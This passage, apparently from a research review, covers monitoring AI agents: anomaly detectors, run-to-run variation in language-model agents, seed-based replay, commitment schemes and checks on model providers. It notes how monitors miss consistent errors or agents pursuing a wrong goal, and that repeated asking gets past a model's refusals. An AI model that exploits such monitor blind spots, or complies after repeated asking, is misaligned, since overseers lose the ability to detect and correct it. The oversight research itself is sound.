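z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

With one action dimension, this score is minus half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the predictions are right, a healthy agent's average score is always −d/2, where d is the number of action dimensions, however varied its behavior. Suppose the expected speed is 1 m/s and the robot moves at 1.3 m/s. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s, the score is −4.5, far below the healthy average of −0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s, the score equals the healthy average. The correction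 stops a varied agent from causing extra false alarms, but its faults have to be larger to stand out.

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar correction. Its method infers a reward function from an agent's normal behavior and uses it to score new actions. It then divides each score by the standard deviation of the agent's past scores, so that the same threshold can be used for agents with regular habits and agents with varied ones.

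The 2025 detector feeds its scores into a CUSUM procedure that looks for changes in both directions. This should help with the stuck robot, because an agent that suddenly stops varying will have unusually good scores. In four simulated environments, the AUC was at least 0.99 against the attack designed to do the most damage, but as low as 0.58 against an attack that only slightly changed the agent's normal actions.

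In one environment tested by Kazari and colleagues, an agent taking random actions cut the team's reward by 19%, about two-thirds of the loss from the most damaging attack, yet the detector's AUC was only 0.68. This casts some doubt on their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can evade the detector.

The bell curve also brings back the problem of the parked bed because it has only one peak. If the robot passes on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the curve peaks over the bed, so driving straight into the bed would get the highest possible score. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not suit behavior with several peaks. They found that the bell curve fitted well in their four environments, but an engineer would need to check the fit for each new robot.

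### Learning what progress looks like

A monitor could also ignore which option the robot chose and ask whether it is getting closer to a goal. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, trained a network on records of normal situations and actions, without telling it what the agents were trying to achieve. From these records, the network estimates a value for each action in each situation, and a value for the situation itself. The monitor then calculates two features over a sliding window of recent decisions:

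- Action optimality is the gap between the values of the actions taken and those of the best actions available.
- Sequential association is the rank correlation between the value of the agent's situation and time. It is close to 1 if the agent keeps moving into better situations.

A standard outlier detector draws a boundary around the normal values of these two features and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. An agent can take different routes and stay inside the boundary, as long as it makes steady progress on each one.

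Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated moon lander, taxis in Chengdu and cargo ships near Australia. They created the anomalies by adding detours or random disturbances to normal trips, or by having a less skilled agent fly the lander.

| Data | Normal behavior | Anomalies caught | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | one goal | 99–100% | 97–100% |
| Taxis | three destinations, limited to roads | 82–84% | 77–79% |
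| Ships | many destinations, open water | 64–76% | 29–33% |

OIL-AD had the best overall score on every dataset, but about two-thirds of its alarms on the ship data were false. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ships' varied destinations, speeds and routes. This is plausible, but the smaller training set may also have contributed, since the network had only 1,291 training examples for the ships and 8,000 for the lander. The variation also came from ships with different goals, not from one randomized policy, so an overseer who knew each ship's destination could account for much of it.

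A randomized policy could be harder for OIL-AD to monitor than varied routes are. One of the taxi anomalies was a driver who took a random action 40% of the time, so OIL-AD was supposed to flag randomness itself as a fault. If engineers trained it on a deterministic robot and later turned on exploration, it could raise alarms about behavior they had chosen. Retraining it on the exploring robot should reduce those alarms, but it would also widen the range of behavior accepted as normal, so the monitor would miss more real faults.

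### Checking decisions against an expert's rules

The other monitors learn what is normal from examples, so they have to learn about harmless variation too. In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) instead asked an expert which parts of the behavior matter. Their method, XPOMCP, analyzes a planner that chooses actions by running many random simulations. The planner doesn't have access to the true state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, called a belief.

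The expert writes a rule with blanks in it, such as "move fast only if the probability that the path is clear is at least x". A solver then finds the value of x that makes the rule fit as many decisions as possible in a record of beliefs and actions. For each decision that still breaks the rule, XPOMCP measures how far the belief behind it lies from the nearest beliefs that satisfy the rule. It flags decisions beyond a set distance for the expert and treats the smaller violations as imprecision in the rule.

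Mazzi and colleagues tested this on a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, then opens the other door to find treasure. They introduced errors by giving the planner a wrong setting for balancing exploration against using what it had learned. XPOMCP's AUC was between 0.993 and 0.999. A general-purpose outlier detector had an AUC of 0.964 and 0.992 at the two lower error rates, but only 0.675 when about 24% of decisions were wrong. That detector does worse when errors are common because it assumes that anomalies are rare, an assumption the expert's rule doesn't depend on.

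In a second test, a simulated robot chose its speed along a path with hidden obstacles. The fitted rule allowed top speed if, for example, the path was at least 91% likely to be clear. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule and XPOMCP flagged four. In the worst case, the robot drove at top speed when its estimated probabilities of a clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed path were almost equal. The researchers checked these decisions by hand because they couldn't compute the correct policy, so this test gives no detection rate.

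They didn't vary the policy's randomness on purpose, but a rule responds to it differently from a learned baseline. A speed rule applies equally in the east and west corridors, so the hospital robot could choose between them at random without causing extra alarms. Randomness would affect the alarms only if it changed the robot's speed. But a rule covers only what the expert thought to include, so a robot that obeyed the speed rule and went to the wrong ward would not set off an alarm.

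## Run-to-run variation in language-model agents

A language-model agent given the same task ten times will often approach it in several different ways. The runs differ in what the agent writes, including its tool calls, which are instructions to other software to do things like search emails, book a meeting or delete a file. Researchers have compared thousands of such runs, mainly to find out whether variation is associated with failure.

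These studies provide only indirect evidence about oversight, because none of them measured what an overseer noticed and a failed run is not necessarily an anomaly. An agent working as its developers intended can still get a task wrong. But the studies help show which differences between runs an overseer can ignore.

### From one token to a different run

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

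pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. The software draws a token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose an agent could begin a task by searching the user's emails or by opening the calendar, and the score for searching is higher by 2. It will search first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 95% of the time at 0.7 and 98% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it will almost always search first.

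Even if each choice is only slightly random, two long runs are likely to differ. Suppose a run has 20 points at which the model has a 5% chance of taking the less likely of two options. Two runs will agree at any one of these points with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If the points are independent, the runs will agree at all 20 only 14% of the time.

In practice, the points where runs can differ aren't independent, because each output depends on everything the model has already written and on the result of every tool call. For example, one run might search for "Acme meeting" and another for "Acme Corp". The runs may move further apart if the searches return different emails, since each run's next call will respond to different information, but they may come back together if both searches return the same email. How much the runs differ therefore depends on the tools as well as the model.

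Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested three temperatures on 20 questions, with five runs of each. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same path every time, while at 0.7 they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 different paths per question. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 paths even at zero. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points for each of the four models in this test, but an older model, GPT-4o, was nine points more accurate at zero on a separate set of questions.

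An overseer can't reliably tell from an agent's settings how random its behavior will be. On the service Mehta used, Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical paths in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. It began to vary properly only after a change to a second sampling setting.

### Measuring how alike two runs are

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending them a message. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

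To compare two runs, Yagubyan lists the names of the tools in the order the agent called them and computes

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer list).

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Suppose two runs search the emails, look up a contact and create a calendar event, while a third run also checks the calendar after searching the emails. The first two runs have a similarity of 1. Each differs from the third by one insertion, and the longer list has four calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The score for the task is the average over all pairs, here 0.83.

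A second score compares the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in for each call. It divides the number of details that match by the number of distinct details in the two calls together. If two runs create an event with the same date, time and length but different titles, three of the five distinct details match, so the score is 0.6.

The average score was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The argument score is lower partly because it compares calls by position, so one extra call at the start of a run can make every later call look different even if the arguments are the same. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

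Vague instructions made agents less consistent. On requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument consistency was 0.52 and tool similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.72 and 0.89 on clearer tasks. An employer might therefore give an overseer a steadier baseline just by writing clearer instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues include the same edit-distance formula in a broader set of measures. They use "predictability" to mean how well the agent's stated confidence predicts whether it succeeded, not how well an observer can foresee its actions.

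| Group | Measure | How it works (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for success rate p, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average divergence between runs' action frequencies |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance, divided by the longer length |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
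| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |

With only five runs per task, the outcome measure gives erratic agents slightly too high a score. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2.

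Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of actions varied much more than the types of action, whereas Yagubyan found fairly stable sequences. The tasks may explain the difference. Even Yagubyan's hard tasks averaged only three calls, which leaves little room for reordering, while many of Rabanser and colleagues' tasks involved open-ended web research.

### Which differences go with failure

In Yagubyan's experiment, agents were correct 90.2% of the time on model–task combinations with high tool similarity and 61.2% of the time on those with low similarity. Yagubyan describes this as a split at the median, but also reports nearly the same figures for the highest and lowest thirds, with 77% in the middle. Argument consistency had no statistically significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

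That conclusion goes too far. The correlation between argument consistency and correctness was 0.12, but with this much data the true correlation could be around 0.3, close to the 0.32 found for tool similarity. The argument score also counts every mismatch equally, so two runs that give a meeting different titles score 0.6, the same as two runs that book it on different days. Most of the variation in the experiment was probably harmless, such as a different capital letter in a name or a different phrase in a search. But an overseer who ignored all arguments would miss an email to the wrong person. A rule that checks the few details that matter, such as the recipient or the amount of a payment, would catch that without flagging differences in wording.

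Yagubyan also proposes a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference run and flags any difference for review. Yagubyan justifies this by saying that those calls capture 60% of all behavioral variation. But the 60% is the share of first differences between runs that occurred in those two calls, so it doesn't measure how much the runs differed afterwards or whether the difference did any harm. Two runs might open with different searches and then do exactly the same things, or match for five calls until one of them deletes a file. Most runs were also only two or three calls long, so it isn't surprising that most first differences came in the first two.

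The comparison of 90.2% with 61.2% doesn't support the monitor either. It shows that agents fail more often on tasks where their runs vary, but because similarity is measured across ten runs together, it doesn't show that the unusual run is the one that fails.

Other studies suggest that early calls do little to predict failure. In Mehta's main experiment, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, while Claude's and GPT-5's had diverged on only 4–6%. The level of agreement at that step predicted wrong answers with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) found that agreement on the first action was usually close to useless on three sets of simulated customer-service tasks, because agents nearly always began by sending the user a message.

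The best evidence on when runs go wrong comes from comparing successes and failures by the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) covers 22 models that each attempted 108 long tasks three times, with about 20 rounds of tool calls per task. In 515 cases, a model both succeeded and failed on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference between those runs.

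For each task, Lee defined the canonical set of tools as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score was the number of tools it shared with this set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. For example, a run that used all four tools in a canonical set plus one other would score 0.8.

Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs, a statistically clear but small difference, and were closer to the canonical set in only about 60% of cases. Lee found no detectable difference during the first half of the runs. The difference became detectable at the three-quarter mark and was largest at the end. The choice of first tool didn't predict the outcome.

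After the agent called a tool outside the canonical set, the chance that its next call would also be outside the set rose from about 18% to about 41%. Lee calls this drift self-reinforcing, and it shows how an early difference can spread. But the agent still usually returned to the canonical tools on the call after a stray one.

Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tested this. An overseer watching a live run doesn't know when it is three-quarters finished. Discouraging unusual tools also might not help, because an agent may be using them to get around a problem it has already hit. Their use can still be a useful warning, but these results suggest that the warning tends to come late.

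### Using disagreement as a warning

An overseer could instead run the agent several times and look more closely when the answers differ. Mehta tested this with 8,000 runs, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the agents could search, retrieve a document or give an answer. Each model's accuracy was 82–87% on questions where its ten runs took at most two different paths, and 41–65% where they took four or more.

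Hard questions could explain much of this, since they may cause both varied behavior and wrong answers. Mehta measured each question's difficulty by how often all four models got it right. Among the easy questions, the advantage of consistent behavior shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. After statistical adjustment for difficulty across all questions, the relationship between consistency and accuracy remained fairly strong for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. The adjustment may be slightly too severe, because the difficulty measure included each model's own results.

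An overseer who only wants to know which answers to check can mostly ignore whether runs disagree because a question is difficult or for some other reason. The table shows what would happen if the overseer ran each question three times and accepted an answer only when all three runs agreed. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | All three runs agree | Accuracy when they agree | Share of errors with full agreement |
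|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 61.8% of questions | 87.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 62% |

This is a useful filter for three of the models, but it triples the cost of running the agent, sends 35–46% of questions to the overseer, and still misses between a quarter and three-fifths of the errors. Taking the majority answer of the three runs helped much less, raising accuracy by at most two points.

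Rerunning an agent is also unsafe when its actions have lasting effects, since three runs could result in three emails or three payments. The overseer would need a copy of the environment where actions have no real-world effects.

Asking the agent how confident it is takes less compute but predicts errors inconsistently. When Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence, the ratings predicted errors with an AUC of 0.48–0.55, compared with 0.65–0.74 for disagreement between runs. Bouchard and Chauhan had models judge whether their own runs had succeeded. On a general tool-use benchmark, the probability the models gave to success had an AUC of 0.75–0.85. On airline customer-service tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, so for some models higher confidence was associated with failure, though the samples were small.

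An agent's stated confidence can be right on average and still not help an overseer decide what to check. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 80 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 20 are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found roughly this pattern on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and files. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones but not noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures.

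Newer and more capable models did not always behave more consistently. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. If so, some of the extra variation may be harmless.

### How much of the error is random

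An agent can fail because it reliably does the wrong thing or because it sometimes does the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by splitting a model's error into a systematic part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance. On programming tasks, they scored each piece of code by which tests it passed. If an agent passes a given test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a systematic part, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p).

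| How often the agent passes | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

For a single test, the random share equals the pass rate, which is also the chance that an agent would pass on a second try after failing. A high share therefore means that rerunning the agent can reveal its failures, not that the agent is bad.

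Hägele and colleagues sampled Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times per question in most experiments. The random share of error rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs had a substantially higher random share, even though both groups were about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became less random on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

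The researchers infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, comparing runs will become more useful as agents take on longer tasks. But the inference goes well beyond the data. The multiple-choice runs had different worked examples in their prompts, so some of the variance came from the prompts rather than sampling. More importantly, the random share mainly reflects the most common errors, and a rare but systematic error could do more damage than all the random ones. An agent that made 99 random slips and consistently followed one harmful goal would look almost entirely random on this measure.

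### Decisions that change between runs

Overseers should worry most about variation in an agent's decisions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three out of five identical requests and refuses it on the other two. Its outcome consistency for that task would be 0.04. Each run might follow a sensible-looking sequence of steps, so an overseer who saw only one would have no reason to object.

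Whether a model refuses a harmful request can likewise depend on the seed. The experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier is strong evidence of this, because a model that looked safe on a single test gave harmful answers to most of the same requests when sampled thousands of times. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably record a refusal, and would need 45 tries for a 90% chance of seeing the model comply. A user who keeps asking needs the model to comply only once, and has a 64% chance of that within 20 tries.

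A model's answers to questions about its own future can also vary. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, its response changed with nearly every sample. Because the question has no correct answer to measure bias against, they converted the responses into vectors and measured how widely the vectors spread. This shows that the responses differed, but not whether the model would have acted differently. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their variety, is better suited to that question. A single answer to such a question, whether alarming or reassuring, is poor evidence of a settled goal.

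An overseer can therefore usually ignore changes in wording, and can often ignore changes in the order of independent steps. A change in whether the agent refuses a request, makes a payment or deletes something deserves investigation, even if each run looks reasonable. Missing or unusual tools are an intermediate case, because they are associated with failure on average, but too weakly to justify stopping every run where they occur.

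### Agents that fail the same way every time

Comparing runs can't expose a mistake the agent makes in every run. In Mehta's experiment, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had a wrong majority answer even though the model took no more than two paths. These made up 25% of the questions Llama got wrong by majority and 61% of those Claude got wrong. Claude was the most accurate and consistent of the four models, but comparing runs would miss a larger share of its errors.

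About 30% of the consistent wrong answers on the hardest questions were marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real mistakes.

Failed runs can also agree with one another, though less often than successful ones. Bouchard and Chauhan had a separate model judge whether pairs of customer-service runs reached the same outcome. It judged that they did in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded and in 40% of pairs where both failed. How reliably agreement indicates success therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, the chance that two agreeing runs are right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If the share of tasks on which it always succeeds is only 11%, the chance falls to about 23%.

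In some of their tests, greater agreement between runs was associated with failure. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of 50 airline tasks on all four attempts, and its runs of each of those tasks were about as similar to one another as its runs of the tasks it sometimes solved. Agreement about which types of action to take had an AUC of 0.22 as a predictor of success. Only ten of the scored runs succeeded, so this figure is imprecise, but an overseer who took agreement as a sign of success would have judged these runs poorly.

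This problem could arise often on long tasks. All three runs failed in 65% of the model-task combinations that Lee studied. The runs may have failed in different ways, but an overseer who looked for a mix of successes and failures would have found nothing unusual.

A second agent may not help if it uses the same model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks will both fail on 1% of tasks if their failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on exactly the same tasks.

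The same limit applies to an agent that has had a wrong goal from the start, because its past runs will form a baseline in which pursuing that goal looks normal. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. The problems in the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, mostly concern models that need less visible reasoning and have more control over what it shows, and randomness is not the main cause of these problems.

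To catch a consistent error, an overseer has to compare the agent's behavior with an outside standard, such as a rule, a known answer or an expert's judgment. The overseer has to check some runs that look ordinary, but may not need to check many. If an agent sends every invoice to the wrong department, carefully checking any one of them will reveal the mistake, and an engineer can reproduce it at will.

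## Randomness that the overseer can see, replay or use

An agent's choice is random only relative to what an observer knows. Programs usually get their random choices from a pseudorandom generator, which uses fixed arithmetic to turn a seed into a long series of numbers that look random. Suppose the hospital robot computes a number between 0 and 1 from its seed and the trip number, and goes west if the result is below 0.1. A visitor who has watched it for a year can say only that it has a 10% chance of going west on the next trip. An overseer who has the seed can run the same calculation and find out in advance which corridor the robot will take.

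At the junction, the visitor's uncertainty about the agent's action A, given the situation S, is H(A | S) = 0.47 bits. The overseer also knows the seed K, so the overseer's uncertainty is H(A | S, K) = 0. Only the overseer's uncertainty matters for oversight, and designers can reduce it without making the agent any less random to everyone else.

### Checking choices against a seed

An overseer with the seed can check each trip separately, while one without it has to wait for the proportions of east and west trips to look wrong. In the table below, the third column uses Lorden's formula with one false alarm per 10,000 trips, and the last column gives the average wait for a trip that contradicts the seed.

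| Normal policy | Fault | Trips needed without the seed | Trips needed with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East 90%, west 10% | Goes west 30% of the time | 60 | 3 |
| East 90%, west 10% | Chooses by coin toss | 18 | 2 |
| East 90%, west 10% | Stuck going east | 87 | 10 |
| East 50%, west 50% | Chooses by coin toss | never detected | 2 |

The last row shows the fault that an overseer could never detect from a record of corridors alone. The faulty robot still uses each corridor half the time, but on the wrong trips, so an overseer with the seed can detect the fault almost at once. The seed helps less when the robot is stuck going east, because nine trips in ten should go east anyway.

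These figures assume that the overseer knows the robot's policy and everything it sensed. If a cleaning cart blocks the east corridor and the overseer doesn't know about it, a correct detour will look like a fault.

### Committing before the draw

A seed is good evidence only if nobody could have chosen it to get the result they wanted. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law-review article on automated decisions, Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out that a badly designed random process can excuse almost any result. Even if a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper. A corrupt operator can also rerun a program until it gives the desired answer. Someone who wanted the 90/10 robot to go west on a particular trip would have a 90% chance of finding a seed that worked within 22 tries.

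The remedy they propose works roughly as follows:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the program before making any decisions. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It is a short string computed from a file, which doesn't reveal the file but lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed.
2. The operator commits to the inputs in the same way, and to the order in which the program will process them. Otherwise an operator who knew the seed could rearrange the cases to give favored ones the best random numbers.
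3. The operator and outsiders fix the seed by mixing several numbers, at least some of which the operator can't control, such as the result of a public dice roll.
4. The program derives all its random choices from the seed.
5. An auditor reruns the program on the committed inputs and checks that the results match. If the program or inputs must stay secret, the operator can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they produce the announced result without revealing them.

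Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. The lottery's software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, even with the code. In the lottery for fiscal year 2012, officials first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspected favoritism. With a committed program and a public seed, outsiders could have checked for both errors and favoritism.

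The hospital could use a version of this scheme by committing to a new seed every morning and publishing it the next day. An auditor could then check every trip from the day before, without letting people in the corridors predict the current day's trips. An overseer who needs to step in during a trip would need the seed before it is published, and would have to keep it secret.

Auditors can also use committed randomness to choose what to inspect. If 5% of an agent's logs contain violations, a random sample of 60 logs has a 95% chance of including at least one, but a sample picked by the company may include none. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol in which the company first commits to every item. A public random value, generated after that commitment, then determines the sample. The protocol also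 stops a company from abandoning an unlucky draw and trying again.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) applies the same order of events to a language model's computation. The provider commits to the intermediate results of every chunk, and the verifier then picks some chunks for the provider to prove correct. For one run of Llama-2-70B, the provider committed to 163 chunks and proved five. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check, and the verifier didn't need the model's weights. An audit that checks so few chunks would usually miss a single false one, so it is better at catching widespread cheating.

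### Why the same prompt can give different text

Replay works only if the same program, inputs and seed always give the same result. Language models often give different results even at a temperature of zero, when they should need no seed.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A language model adds many numbers to score each possible next token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues its answer from a different word.

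Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that the nondeterminism comes mainly from changes in how many requests a server processes together, rather than from the order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed. The server's software divides up the additions differently depending on the size of this batch, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but the variation looks random to users because each sees only their own request.

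The company asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

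Making the outputs reproducible slowed the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

The differences in the Feynman answers were harmless, at least where the answers first diverged, but the same mechanism can change what an agent does. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) gave a model 188 requests that called for a software tool. Changing the shape of the batch changed the tool call on two of them, or about 1%, so an agent that makes hundreds of calls could run into this several times.

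### Making replay cheaper

The slowdown from batch-invariant arithmetic can be much larger on large models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that it cut tokens generated per second by up to 74%. Their alternative keeps the fast routines but always gives them a batch of the same shape. The server reads each prompt on its own, then generates text for up to 256 requests at once and fills any empty places with dummy entries. This produced 15–324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method. It wastes computation when the server is nearly idle, because most of the batch is then dummy entries.

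The system also ties each random number sequence to a request instead of to a position in the batch, so sampled answers are repeatable too. In a test, 32 prompts gave identical results alone and in a batch for each of three models. The answers were at most eight tokens long, too short to show a divergence as late as the one in the Feynman answers, which came at the 103rd token. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly. This is better evidence than matching words, because rounding errors usually show up in the probabilities long before they change a word.

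Other methods make only some requests reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it with a slower deterministic method and goes back if the two disagree. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the computation only for protected requests, which added less than 1% to the time taken by ordinary batching in the same software. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than those Zhao and colleagues used. If the result holds for larger models, an operator could make only an agent's payments and deletions replayable, with little slowdown.

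A setting labeled "deterministic" may not cover everything a server does. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied the batch, how the server split up a long prompt and its reuse of earlier work. With one model, Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of two widely used serving systems failed to reproduce some results in every category of test. They compared scores bit by bit, so the text may often have been the same. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that it would in general, under certain assumptions about the hardware and software. It was slower than both systems' standard modes.

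### Checking a provider's model with a shared seed

A seed can help an overseer even when it doesn't make outputs perfectly reproducible. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses one to check whether a company is running the model it claims to run. Zhu and colleagues addressed the same problem by comparing each response with 100 reference samples.

Many serving systems pick a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each token's score zᵢ and taking the highest total:

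chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where T is the temperature. The random numbers follow from the seed, so a verifier with the seed and its own copy of the model can recompute every total. If the provider's token isn't the verifier's favorite, the verifier measures how far its total falls short. Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "east", 8.30 for "west" and 5.10 for "north". An answer of "west" is probably a rounding difference. An answer of "north" is hard to explain unless the provider used a different model, seed or setting.

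More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Averaging the shortfalls detected a model stored at 4-bit precision almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and subtler changes usually took a few thousand. The clearest evidence that the seed helps comes from a comparison with the average surprisal of the provider's tokens, a score that doesn't use the seed. That score needed roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes, including 4-bit storage. A dishonest provider could also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right, but this didn't work against the seeded check.

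In one setting, the seeded check missed a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, which the surprisal score detected. Karvonen and colleagues had accepted several types of hardware as legitimate for one model, and the extra rounding differences hid the change from the seeded check. Combining the shortfalls in a different way fixed this.

The method requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model, though the model's owner can use it on its own servers. The verifier also needs the seed. Checking only at temperature zero removes the need for a seed, but a dishonest provider could then run the proper model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

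### Estimating what another policy would have done

Randomness can also give the overseer information that a deterministic agent's logs would lack. Suppose the hospital is considering a new policy and wants to know how it would perform before letting the robot use it. If the robot recorded the probability of each action it took, the old logs can provide an estimate. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the basic formula is

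V = (1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the result of trip i. The ratio is an importance weight, as in the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used.

Suppose the 90/10 robot makes 1,000 trips, and r is 1 if the medicine arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. Of 900 trips east, 720 are on time, and of 100 trips west, 90 are. The hospital wants to know what would happen if the robot used each corridor half the time. Each trip east gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each trip west gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the estimate is

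(720 × 0.56 + 90 × 5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.85.

The hospital can expect the new policy to raise the share of deliveries that arrive on time from 81% to 85%, and it didn't have to try the policy on patients to find out.

If the robot had always gone east, the logs would contain no trips west and π_old(west) would be zero. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that in such cases the formula in effect counts every untried action as worth nothing. Here it would give 0.5 × 0.80 = 40%, less than half the correct figure, however many trips the robot made. This is a practical problem because large companies often prefer deterministic systems. In the advertising auctions described in *Breaking Determinism* (2025), for example, the highest bidder always wins, so the logs don't show how the losing advertisements would have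 done.

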